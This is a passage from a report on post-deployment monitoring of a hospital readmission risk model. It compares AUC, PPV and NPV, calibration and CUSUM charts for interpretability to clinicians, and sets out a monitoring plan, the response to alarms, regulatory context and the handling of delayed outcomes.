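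"Interpretability" can mean that clinicians know a metric and read it correctly, that the number on the monitoring chart has a clear meaning, such as a count of patients, or that the alarm points to a cause or an action. Feng and colleagues seem to rate interpretability mostly by how familiar a metric is. They call overall PPV and NPV interpretable because they are standard metrics and the hospital had used them to approve the model. They call the over-confidence statistic "not very interpretable" because it doesn't track a standard metric.

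### How well do clinicians know these metrics?

Mingels (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The clinicians found it hard to turn an AUC into something clinically meaningful, although Feng and colleagues remark that AUC "may be highly interpretable". One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is still not good if its balance between sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question at hand. Another could work out what the metrics meant each time, but couldn't immediately tell whether a value was good. Participants preferred measures tied to a treatment threshold, such as sensitivity and specificity, or the numbers of false positives and false negatives.

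The study was small, and its participants were probably more interested in AI than most. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn, and 18 of the 26 clinicians they invited declined. All eight who took part worked in specialist centres. They commented on documents that describe a model to new users, not on alarms, and nobody tested whether they understood the metrics they preferred.

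Such a test matters because clinicians can overestimate their understanding. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies. In one, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood sensitivity, specificity and PPV, but only one could define any of them in an interview. In another, fewer than 1% of doctors said they knew and used ROC curves, from which the AUC is calculated. That was the only study in the review to cover such an overall measure of accuracy, and it relied on self-reports.

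Clinicians misread PPV too. In one of the reviewed studies, 76% identified the correct definition of sensitivity and 61% identified that of PPV. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* describes earlier research in which clinicians often confused the two. In the earlier example, 60 of the 200 flagged patients and 80 of the 800 unflagged patients are readmitted, so the PPV is 30% and the sensitivity is 60/140, or 43%. Someone who confuses the two measures would think the model identifies only 30% of readmissions. If the PPV then fell, they would worry about missed patients, when the direct consequence is more unnecessary visits.

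Most of this research asked people to calculate the probability of disease from a test's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence of the disease. In 13 of the studies that Whiting and colleagues reviewed, between 0% and 61% of participants got it right. A monitoring team can spare clinicians this calculation by counting how many flagged patients came back. Five studies also found that people did better with natural frequencies, which are counts such as "8 of 10 women with cancer and 99 of 990 without it test positive". These counts make it fairly easy to see that 8 of 107 women with a positive test have cancer. The evidence therefore supports writing "30 of every 100 flagged patients came back" instead of "the PPV is 30%", but it doesn't support dropping PPV from monitoring.

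NPV may need even more care, because in the one study that tested only negative results, 56% of participants thought a negative result made the disease more likely.

For calibration, the closest evidence concerns the ratio of observed to expected infections, which US hospitals use to judge how well they prevent central-line bloodstream infections. Govindan, Chopra and Iwashyna gave 97 clinicians an 11-question test on this ratio in *Do Clinicians Understand Quality Metric Data?* (2017), with the data on screen throughout. Of the participants, 95% knew that a lower ratio is better, but only 46% could work out the new ratio if the expected number halved. They averaged 43% on five questions about what the figures meant. Members of hospital quality committees did no better than others. The researchers recruited participants from their own Twitter followers, who may well know more about such data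 than most clinicians.

In the hardest question, a coated catheter halves infections at one hospital. Participants had to say what would happen to that hospital's expected number of infections, and 17% answered correctly. The expected number is based on national data, so one hospital's new catheter should not change it. Similarly, in the readmission example, follow-up visits lower the number of patients who return but not the number the model predicted would return without a visit.

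Knowing that "lower is better" could even mislead someone monitoring a model. An observed-to-expected ratio of 0.8 is a good result for a hospital's infection control, but for a readmission model it can mean that the predictions are too high.

In their guidance on performance measures, Van Calster and colleagues call the calibration intercept and slope "harder to interpret" and recommend a calibration plot instead. This is also expert judgement, and there appears to be no published experiment testing whether clinicians read calibration plots correctly.

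### What does the number on the chart mean?

Clinicians who know a metric may still not understand a chart of it. Suppose a software update mixes up the records of patients with kidney disease, a tenth of the hospital's patients, so that each of them gets the score of a randomly chosen patient. To keep the counts simple, assume nobody has a follow-up visit. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients with kidney disease.

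| | Patients | Predicted to return | Return before the fault | Return after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 115 | 38 | 38 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 885 | 52 | 52 | 80 |

The PPV in this group falls from 33% to 9%. If the minimum is 31%, the CUSUM for subgroup PPV rises by about 26 (115 × 0.31 − 10), the number of extra flagged patients who would have had to return for the model to meet the minimum. A clinician who expects a percentage would not know how to interpret this count.

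If its sign changes at the hospital's 20% threshold, as suggested earlier, the over-confidence chart adds up errors in both directions. There are 28 too few returns among flagged patients and 28 too many among the others. Subtracting the tolerance of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 leaves 36 errors beyond what the hospital agreed to tolerate. This number is no harder to explain than the 26 on the PPV chart, although Feng and colleagues rated PPV higher.

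Once some patients have visits, the PPV chart has to weight the patients without visits, so its total no longer corresponds to real patients. The over-confidence chart needs no weights, but Feng and colleagues scale the subgroup totals on both charts by their variability, so neither has a natural unit.

A hospital can avoid the problem by plotting the metric itself once a month, with control lines that mark the range expected by chance. Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev (2017), in *The Use of Control Charts by Laypeople and Hospital Decision-Makers*, tested such charts on 47 consultants, managers and other decision-makers at one English hospital trust. Participants saw 12 months of data on how many emergency patients waited more than four hours, and only 24 saw control lines.

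| | With control lines | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether any month was beyond chance | 63% | 4% |
| Correctly read whether the chart called for an investigation | 79% | 9% |
| Would do what the chart recommended | 68% | 39% |

The first two differences are far too large to be due to chance, though we would expect people to struggle to judge chance variation on a chart that doesn't show it. The evidence for the third is weaker. Its percentages correspond to about 16 of 24 people and 9 of 23, and an exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.08, although the paper reports one below 0.001. In a companion experiment with 170 university students, control lines helped the students spot an unusual month but did not significantly improve their decisions about whether to investigate.

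Schmidtke and colleagues also describe a 2004 randomised trial in which hospital board members looked at death rates at different health providers. Those who saw funnel charts, which show how much variation to expect by chance at each provider's size, called for fewer investigations than those who saw ranked lists. For one set of data, they called for an average of 1.0 investigations, compared with 4.5 among those who saw ranked lists. Charts with limits can therefore help people avoid investigating chance variation.

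None of these experiments used a CUSUM. Surgical departments often use a simpler related chart, the variable life-adjusted display (VLAD), which plots the running total of expected deaths minus observed deaths. *Application of Variable Life Adjusted Displays (VLAD) on Victorian Admitted Episodes Dataset* calls the VLAD relatively straightforward and suggests that it may help to engage clinicians. That seems plausible because the VLAD counts patients, but no one appears to have published a test of how accurately clinicians read VLADs or CUSUMs.

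It is also unclear how much training helps. Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, randomly assigned English hospitals to receive training in control charts immediately or later. In the 15 hospitals that took part, control charts' share of all charts in board papers rose by 29 percentage points with training and by 30 without it. Of 33 trainees who gave feedback, 31 said they had learned something, but nobody tested them. The paper also cites a trial in which control charts reduced harmful events in surgery, though an outside organisation had prepared the charts. Charts may therefore help staff even though nobody has measured how well staff read them.

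### One alarm in three versions

After the kidney fault, the overall AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.77. A hospital could tell its wards:

> The readmission model is getting slightly worse at distinguishing patients who come back from those who do not. Given one patient of each kind, it gives the higher risk to the readmitted patient 77 times in 100, down from 80.

A nurse or doctor can't do much with an alarm that reports only a small fall in overall AUC. If the model has become less accurate only for patients with kidney disease, the alarm doesn't show that, so staff might distrust every score or, more likely, ignore the alarm because the fall sounds trivial. They also can't tell whether anything is wrong with the model, since AUC also falls when patients become more alike.

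An alarm for subgroup PPV leads to a more useful message:

> Of every 100 patients with kidney disease whom the model flags, about 9 now come back within 30 days, down from 33.

This message identifies the patients and shows that most of their flags are now wrong, but it doesn't cover the patients with kidney disease whom the model fails to flag. Of every 1,000 patients with kidney disease, 80 now return without being flagged, up from 52. Cancelling visits for flagged patients would save the ward time but wouldn't help the 28 extra patients the model now misses. The message also doesn't show whether the scores still rank patients correctly. If they did, the hospital could correct the predicted risks and keep using the model, but here the ranking is worthless.

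To write the calibration version, an analyst has to compare predicted and observed risks among patients with kidney disease:

> The readmission score has stopped working for patients with kidney disease. Those with high scores are now readmitted as often as those with low scores, about 9 in 100 in each group. We ask you not to use the score for these patients until we have fixed it.

This alarm is the most useful of the three because it covers both flagged and unflagged patients, and the team can turn it directly into an instruction. The team still can't tell from it what caused the fault or when it began.

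The message to the ward also depends on how the analyst summarises calibration. The model predicted that 90 of the 1,000 patients with kidney disease would return, and 90 did. A message giving only these totals would be true but would hide the fault. A calibration report needs to show at least high and low predicted risks separately.

### From the alarm to a cause

Real alarms are often more ambiguous than this example. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes LACE+, a model used at Vanderbilt University Medical Center to predict readmission within 30 days. Its observed-to-expected ratio showed no trend for two and a half years from January 2018, then possibly began to fall in the last year of data. The hospital may have become better at preventing readmissions, or the model may have begun to overestimate risk. The first explanation is natural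 at Vanderbilt, which used the predictions as a benchmark for quality of care, but a team using them to choose patients for follow-up would have to consider the second. The records also omit readmissions to other hospitals, so the ratio could fall just because more patients went elsewhere.

The other model predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts. Its team tracked the number needed to screen, which is how many flagged patients staff would have to screen to find one true case, or 1 divided by the PPV. The monthly median was 19 in the first year, but the number jumped in February 2021 and the median from then on was 136, which corresponds to a fall in PPV from 5.3% to 0.7%. The medical center had started using the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group the median was still 22, so the model had not deteriorated. The number needed to screen showed the extra workload,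 but explaining it required a breakdown by patient group.

The next table judges each target on all three meanings of interpretability.

| Target | Do clinicians know it? | What does the charted number mean? | What does an alarm suggest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | By name, but they find it hard to apply | The AUC itself, if plotted by month | Ranking is worse, or patients are more alike |
| Overall PPV and NPV | Partly, and better as counts of patients | On a CUSUM, how far results fall short of the minimum | More unnecessary visits or more missed patients, somewhere in the hospital |
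| Subgroup PPV and NPV | As for overall PPV and NPV | The same, for one group | Which patients to look at first |
| Calibration curve | Untested | Observed risk at each predicted risk | Whether risks are too high or too low, and for whom if drawn by subgroup |
| No over-confident risks | No, it isn't a standard metric | Errors beyond the tolerance | Some predictions are too extreme, perhaps since launch |

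On this evidence, Feng and colleagues are probably right to rate subgroup PPV and NPV highly, provided staff see them displayed as counts. Their comment about AUC is harder to defend. AUC has a simple definition, but neither the interviews nor the worked example suggests that a ward could do much with an AUC alarm.

### Is the change large enough to matter?

A hospital with enough data will detect changes that make no practical difference. The large hospital discharges 26,000 patients with a score each year, enough for a single test of the calibration intercept to have 80% power to detect true odds only 7% higher than the predicted odds. With that difference, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has an actual risk of 21%. The only patients who wrongly miss a visit are those with a predicted risk between 19% and 20%, about 1% of the total, and their actual risk is barely above the 20% threshold.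 The loss of net benefit is equivalent to missing one returning patient in about 15,000 discharges.

If the true odds are twice the predicted odds, everyone with a predicted risk between 11% and 20%, or 14% of patients, should get a visit but doesn't. The loss is equivalent to missing about ten returning patients per 1,000 discharges, roughly 150 times the loss from the other change. Both changes can produce a statistically significant result, so a team can't tell from the p-value alone which has happened.

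*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that errors near a decision threshold are the most likely to affect care, and that researchers have not settled how to define an acceptable range of performance. One solution is to build a tolerance into the monitoring criterion, as Feng and colleagues do with a tolerance of two percentage points. The hospital then needs a clinical reason for the size of the tolerance it chooses.

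PPV has a natural limit, because the hospital accepts at most four unnecessary visits for each useful one. A PPV of 33% means two unnecessary visits for each useful one, and a PPV of 31% means 2.2, so few people would want an alarm for that change. Flagged patients with kidney disease have a PPV of 9%, which means ten unnecessary visits for each useful one. Whenever a group's PPV is below the threshold, following the flags has a negative net benefit, so the hospital would do better to book no visits for that group. The AUC has no comparable limit, because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

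A change can also matter long before anyone can detect it. The small hospital discharges five patients with kidney disease a week and flags about seven of them in three months. Even if none of those seven came back, a model working as intended would produce that result 6% of the time. A report of "no significant change" for such a group should therefore include the number of patients, so that readers don't take it as reassurance.

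### Can an obscure statistic trigger a readable report?

Perhaps nobody on the ward needs to understand the statistic that triggers an alarm. The alarm is meant to start an investigation, and the quality team can then report its findings in familiar terms. Feng and colleagues allow for this when they say the over-confidence statistic may be effective despite being hard to interpret.

In a precedent from surgical monitoring, Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, simulated changes in the rate of harmful events and found that a risk-adjusted CUSUM detected them better than a VLAD. They recommend the CUSUM, but suggest that departments preferring to show a VLAD run the CUSUM in the background to raise the alarms.

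The two can even share a chart. The paper on Victorian hospitals gives a formula that turns the CUSUM into a limit for the VLAD:

limit = V + (C − h) / ln ρ

V is the VLAD's current value, C is the CUSUM's current value and h is the CUSUM's control limit. The CUSUM is designed to detect an increase in the odds by a factor of ρ. Suppose the readmission model has predicted 100 returns and 106 patients have come back, so V is −6. If C is 1.2, h is 4 and ρ is 2, the VLAD's limit is −6 − (4 − 1.2)/ln 2, or about −10. The VLAD gets closer to its limit as the CUSUM approaches 4, and both charts signal on the same patient. Staff can therefore follow a count of patients against a limit without getting the alarm any later than they would from the CUSUM.

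A VLAD can still confuse people because it runs from the start of monitoring. After a good year it might stand at +20, then fall to +8 by the time of an alarm. The hospital would get a warning of too many readmissions while the chart still showed fewer than predicted overall. The CUSUM avoids this problem because it can't fall below zero.

A harder problem is that staff may not trust a conclusion they can't check. Govindan and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that clinicians are more likely to act on their own interpretation of data than on someone else's. The change may also look small in the metrics staff know. If the over-confidence chart responds to a fault in a small group, the overall PPV may have fallen by only 0.3 percentage points, and the team will have to explain the alarm. It can do so by reporting that group's results, as in the kidney example, but only if the investigation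 identifies the group.

The readable report can also exaggerate the problem if the team bases it on the same patients who triggered the alarm. On the ten-patient chart described at the start, the alarm came from a run of eight unflagged patients, three of whom returned, for an NPV of 63%. Any run that triggers that chart within ten patients has an apparent NPV of 67% or less, even if the true NPV is still 90%. The bias is smaller on longer charts. The team can warn wards immediately if the danger is serious, but it should use later patients to estimate how much performance has fallen.

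## How can a hospital combine the three targets?

A hospital can use more than one target. Its technical team can monitor a statistic that responds to many kinds of fault, while wards get a number they already understand. Both need a plan, written in advance, that states who checks each number and what happens when it changes.

### What hospitals monitor now

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in use at Stanford Health Care. Integrity monitoring checks that the software runs and that changes to other IT systems have not disrupted it. Performance monitoring checks whether the model stays accurate as clinical practice and data change, and impact monitoring checks whether clinicians and patients still benefit. Each model's monitoring plan names the metrics, when to review them, who must act and what they must do.

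A vendor's summary of the framework, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, gives more detail but is only second-hand evidence. It assigns integrity to engineers, performance to data scientists and informatics staff, and impact to business analysts and owners, with monthly, quarterly or yearly reviews. It lists AUC, PPV and sensitivity as performance metrics but doesn't mention calibration. It also mentions an acceptance band of 75% to 125%. Each metric needs its own tolerance, because applying that band to all of them would let a PPV of 33% fall to 25%, which might be tolerable, but would also let an AUC of 0.80 fall to 0.60.

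Published work on monitoring also favours familiar metrics. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, reviewed 39 sources found in searches up to November 2023. Of these, 27 described accuracy measures such as sensitivity and PPV, 11 the AUC, six calibration and three performance by subgroup. Only nine reported that anyone had tested or used a method in clinical care. Few explained their choice of metric, which Andersen and colleagues suspect was often based on tradition.

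One source argued for lift, which is PPV divided by the outcome rate, because PPV depends heavily on how common the outcome is. But lift can also mislead. In the earlier example where readmissions fell from 20% to 10%, PPV fell from 0.43 to 0.25 while lift rose from 2.1 to 2.5, which would have looked like an improvement even though every predicted risk had become too high.

Many hospitals do less than this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after implementation in 2024. Most institutions covered by the interviews in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) used ad hoc methods. One informatics chief recalled that the hospital had monitored nothing five years earlier and had then settled on annual checks.

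Device makers disclose little about their own surveillance plans. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* reports that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have one. The figure comes from a review of public documents on 692 devices authorised by 2023. The documents for 62 of these devices included a prospective study for post-market surveillance, but some manufacturers may have plans that the documents left out. The figure also doesn't cover models that hospitals build themselves and never submit to the FDA.

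### What regulators ask for

In the US, the rules depend on whether a model counts as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the law excludes some decision-support software, provided, among other things, that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A readmission model that shows its reasons might qualify. One that shows only a number from a random forest would be less likely to. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026 and now generally won't enforce device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria.

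For models that are medical devices, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance recommends reporting performance in important subgroups and at each threshold. Under the draft, prognostic tools may also need a calibration analysis. These recommendations cover the evidence a manufacturer submits before sale. For the period after sale, HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft's advice that manufacturers should generally have a performance monitoring plan. The draft isn't binding, and the FDA has placed the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance.

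The agency is still working out what to require. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure devices' performance in real use, including which metrics and data sources to rely on. Congress has since told it to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee monitoring after deployment.

In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act covers post-market monitoring. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes a way to do this that includes calibration, false positive and false negative rates, and subgroup analysis. It also advises hospitals and suppliers to divide the monitoring duties in their purchase contracts. The law itself does not list these metrics, so hospitals in Europe and the United States still have to decide how large an error to tolerate, and in which groups.

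### Which target fits which use?

Suppose the large hospital, which discharges 500 scored patients a week, has 50 follow-up appointments and gives them to the patients with the highest predicted risks. The ranking determines who gets an appointment, so AUC is relevant, but AUC also counts mistakes among low-risk patients who would never make the list. The share of returning patients who were given an appointment is a more direct measure.

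Calibration within subgroups matters for this list too, even though nobody looks at the predicted risks. If the model predicts half the correct odds for a tenth of patients, those patients get about two of the 50 appointments instead of five, while the overall AUC barely changes. An error that affects everyone equally would leave the list unchanged.

If the model instead triggers an alert at 20%, the hospital needs to know whether patients near that threshold have a risk of about 20%. PPV is useful for judging the workload, but it averages over everyone flagged. With the 9% readmission rate used for the sample-size examples, the software fault that doubles all predicted odds would make the model flag 254 of every 1,000 patients instead of 115, and PPV would fall from 33% to 23%. The alerts still seem worthwhile on average because PPV is above 20%, but the 139 extra patients have an average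 risk of only 15%. Visiting them means almost six unnecessary visits for each useful one, when the hospital had agreed to four.

A clinician who sees the predicted risk itself may use it for decisions that don't depend on a single threshold, such as choosing between a phone call and a home visit. The predictions then have to be calibrated across the whole range of risk and within the groups clinicians treat. AUC is secondary but still useful, because a model that gave everyone the average risk could be calibrated without distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

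### A plan for the readmission model

The readmission model both shows a patient's risk and triggers an alert, so calibration should come first, with PPV and missed readmissions reported to the wards. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) recommends a much longer list of indicators, including override rates, response times and safety events. But each extra chart adds false alarms, so the plan below includes only metrics with a clear trigger for action.

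IHI, a US healthcare quality organisation, reports that some hospitals share responsibility for each model among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. The table uses the same division for the large hospital.

| What to watch | Who | How often | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs and share of patients flagged | IT professional | Daily | Weekly share flagged is outside 7% to 16% |
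| Calibration charts for all patients and five named groups | Data scientist | Weekly | A chart crosses its control limit |
| Returns among flagged and unflagged patients, as counts | Clinical lead, for the wards | Quarterly | Fewer than 20 in 100 flagged patients would return without a visit |
| AUC, calibration curves and a search for unnamed groups | Data scientist | Yearly | AUC falls by 0.03, or the search finds a group |

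The range for the share flagged is about three standard errors either side of the usual 11.5%. Quarterly counts are precise enough for the whole hospital, where about 750 flagged patients give an estimate of PPV to within three percentage points at best. A group with a tenth of the patients would have only about 75 flagged patients a quarter, so its report should cover a rolling year. The yearly fall in AUC should only prompt a closer look, because AUC also falls when patients become more alike.

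The score-based CUSUM from the nausea study is a reasonable choice for the weekly charts because the hospital doesn't have to guess the direction of the error. The hospital should recalibrate the model on its own patients before it starts the charts.

Follow-up visits limit what this chart can detect. In the earlier example, a fault gave patients with kidney disease other people's scores. If nobody had a visit, a single test of the calibration slope would need roughly 80 kidney patients to detect this with 80% power. If every flagged patient has a visit, the chart can use only the unflagged ones, and a test for too many returns among them needs about 530 kidney patients in total. The large hospital discharges that many in 11 weeks, and the small one in two years.

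Assigning some visits at random would help. The hospital could limit this to patients with predicted risks of 20% to 25%, for whom a visit is only slightly better than none by the hospital's exchange rate. This would still need ethical review, and the hospital would learn nothing about patients at higher risk.

The plan should also state which errors are large enough to matter. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* distinguishes a limit on how far performance may fall below its starting level from a fixed minimum. A PPV of 20% is a fixed minimum. For calibration, the hospital might accept an actual risk between 15% and 25% among patients with a prediction of 20%, or between three and six unnecessary visits for each useful one. The analyst applies this tolerance after an alarm, when estimating the size of the error.

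### After an alarm

Feng and colleagues recommend that hospitals use a cause-and-effect diagram, a standard tool in quality improvement, to list possible reasons for a fall in performance. They group the causes into changes in the outcome, changes in the inputs and changes in the relationship between the two. For the readmission model, it makes sense to start with whatever is cheapest to check:

1. The IT professional checks whether inputs, scores and patient identifiers are correct.
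2. The data scientist checks whether the hospital has changed how it records readmissions, and whether every patient has had 30 days of follow-up.
3. The clinical lead checks whether clinicians have changed who gets a visit or what the visit involves.
4. The data scientist draws calibration curves by group to find out which patients the error affects.
5. The data scientist estimates the size of the error on patients who did not contribute to the alarm.
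6. The three decide together whether to repair the data, recalibrate the model, refit it or stop using it, for everyone or for one group.

The large hospital can carry out the fifth step without waiting for new discharges. When the alarm goes off, it has about 2,100 patients who went home in the past 30 days and whose outcomes are still incomplete. About 210 of them belong to a group with a tenth of the patients. Their outcomes will be complete within 30 days, which gives the hospital a fresh sample.

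This second look allows the first chart to be fairly sensitive. Suppose the charts together have a 20% chance of a false alarm in a year, and the hospital tests a new set of patients at the 5% level before it warns the wards. The chance of a false warning is then about 1% a year. The second test can delay a warning by up to 30 days, so the team should skip it if they find an obvious fault, such as scores attached to the wrong patients.

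When a model needs changing, the simplest repair is often best. Feng and colleagues note that refitting can correct more complicated errors but is also more sensitive to noise, and hospitals collect data slowly. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) similarly suggests escalating from pausing a model to recalibrating it and finally retiring it. If the model is a regulated device, the manufacturer may need FDA clearance for a change unless it described that change in a predetermined change control plan. A hospital that buys a model should ask about this before signing the contract.

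### What the plan costs

IHI warns that evaluating models on outcomes such as readmission takes a great deal of time, and that most health systems lack the staff or money to do it comprehensively. As a rough estimate, monitoring takes 180 hours a year if the data scientist spends two hours a week on the charts, the three owners meet for an hour a month, and the yearly review takes 40 hours. If investigating a false alarm takes another 40 hours, a 20% chance of one adds eight hours on average.

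A hospital with 20 such models would need about two full-time staff and should expect around four false alarms a year. Under these assumptions, routine work takes far more staff time than false alarms do, so saving the analyst's time is a poor reason to set very high control limits. Frequent false warnings to wards would do more harm than the lost time, but the confirmation step prevents most of them.

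A small hospital can't get more patient data of its own by spending more, but it could pool data with other hospitals or let the vendor do so. Feng and colleagues note that vendors can learn from many hospitals but have a conflict of interest when judging their own products. They expect hospitals and vendors to share the work, with hospitals making local adjustments and vendors larger updates.

### Late and missing outcomes

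All three targets depend on knowing which patients returned, so a dashboard that counts returns too early can make a good model look faulty. Suppose an analyst evaluates everyone discharged this month on the last day of the month and counts anyone who has not yet returned as staying well. These patients have had an average of 15 days of follow-up. If returns are spread evenly over the 30 days after discharge, the analyst misses half of them.

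| Metric | All returns recorded | Half of returns missing |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| PPV | 33% | 17% |
| NPV | 94% | 97% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.0 | 0.5 |

When some returns are missing because patients have not yet had 30 days, AUC barely changes, since the missing returns are only a small part of the comparison group. PPV and calibration look much worse, while NPV improves. The hospital can avoid this by waiting until every patient in the batch has had 30 days.

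Waiting doesn't reveal returns to a different hospital. If a steady 20% of returns in every group go elsewhere, the analyst can allow for that in the expected numbers. But suppose a new hospital opens near one group of patients, and the share of their returns that go elsewhere rises from 20% to 40%. Their observed-to-expected ratio drops from 0.8 to 0.6, as if the model had begun to overestimate their risk. If the original hospital then recalibrated the model, it would lower their predictions and take visits away from people whose risk had not changed.

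Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring an earlier outcome to shorten the wait. Their example is using deaths within five days as an early warning for a model that predicts 30-day survival. A hospital could monitor a readmission model in the same way, using returns within five days. This hospital books follow-up visits for the fifth day, so the visits can't prevent earlier returns. It can therefore use those returns to check the model's predictions for flagged patients as well as unflagged ones.

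However, early returns are rarer. Suppose a quarter of returns happen within five days and the model ranks them as well as later ones. Detecting doubled predicted odds in all patients then takes about 770 patients instead of 230. The large hospital detects this in just over two weeks instead of almost five, but the small one needs 16 weeks instead of nine. Early returns help even more with the kidney fault because they include flagged patients. The large hospital would need about 270 kidney patients, which would take six weeks, compared with 15 weeks using the 30-day outcomes of unflagged patients.

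A hospital can compute AUC directly on the earlier outcome. PPV and calibration need either a new baseline or, as Feng and colleagues propose, a model that predicts both outcomes. Monitoring the earlier outcome can also miss a fault that affects only later returns, so it should supplement the 30-day charts.

### What input checks can replace

Some faults are visible before any patient returns. If a software fault doubled every patient's predicted odds, the large hospital would flag about 18 patients a day instead of eight. That is nearly four standard deviations above normal, so the IT professional could notice it on the first day, while the calibration chart would take more than 30 days to show the fault.

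But a model can also fail without any change in its inputs or scores, as in the two-district example. The hospital should therefore test performance even when no input check has raised an alarm.

Checks of one variable at a time can miss data errors too. If a fault swapped laboratory results between patients, the hospital's average creatinine, a measure of kidney function, would stay the same. A check that compares creatinine with recorded diagnoses could reveal the fault, because patients with kidney disease would suddenly have normal results. According to one of the sources that Andersen and colleagues reviewed, charts of single variables don't detect changes in how variables relate to each other.

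Charts of each variable's importance to the model have a similar limit. Feng and colleagues explain that a variable's measured importance can rise because more patients have values the model weights heavily, even if the variable has become less predictive.

Input alarms are also hard to interpret. Andersen and colleagues call the relation between these alarms and actual performance highly unpredictable, and the chest X-ray study found no fall in AUC despite a large change in the patients. An input alarm is a good reason to check the data feed the same day. If the new values are genuine, the hospital should leave the model unchanged until outcomes show whether its predictions are still right.
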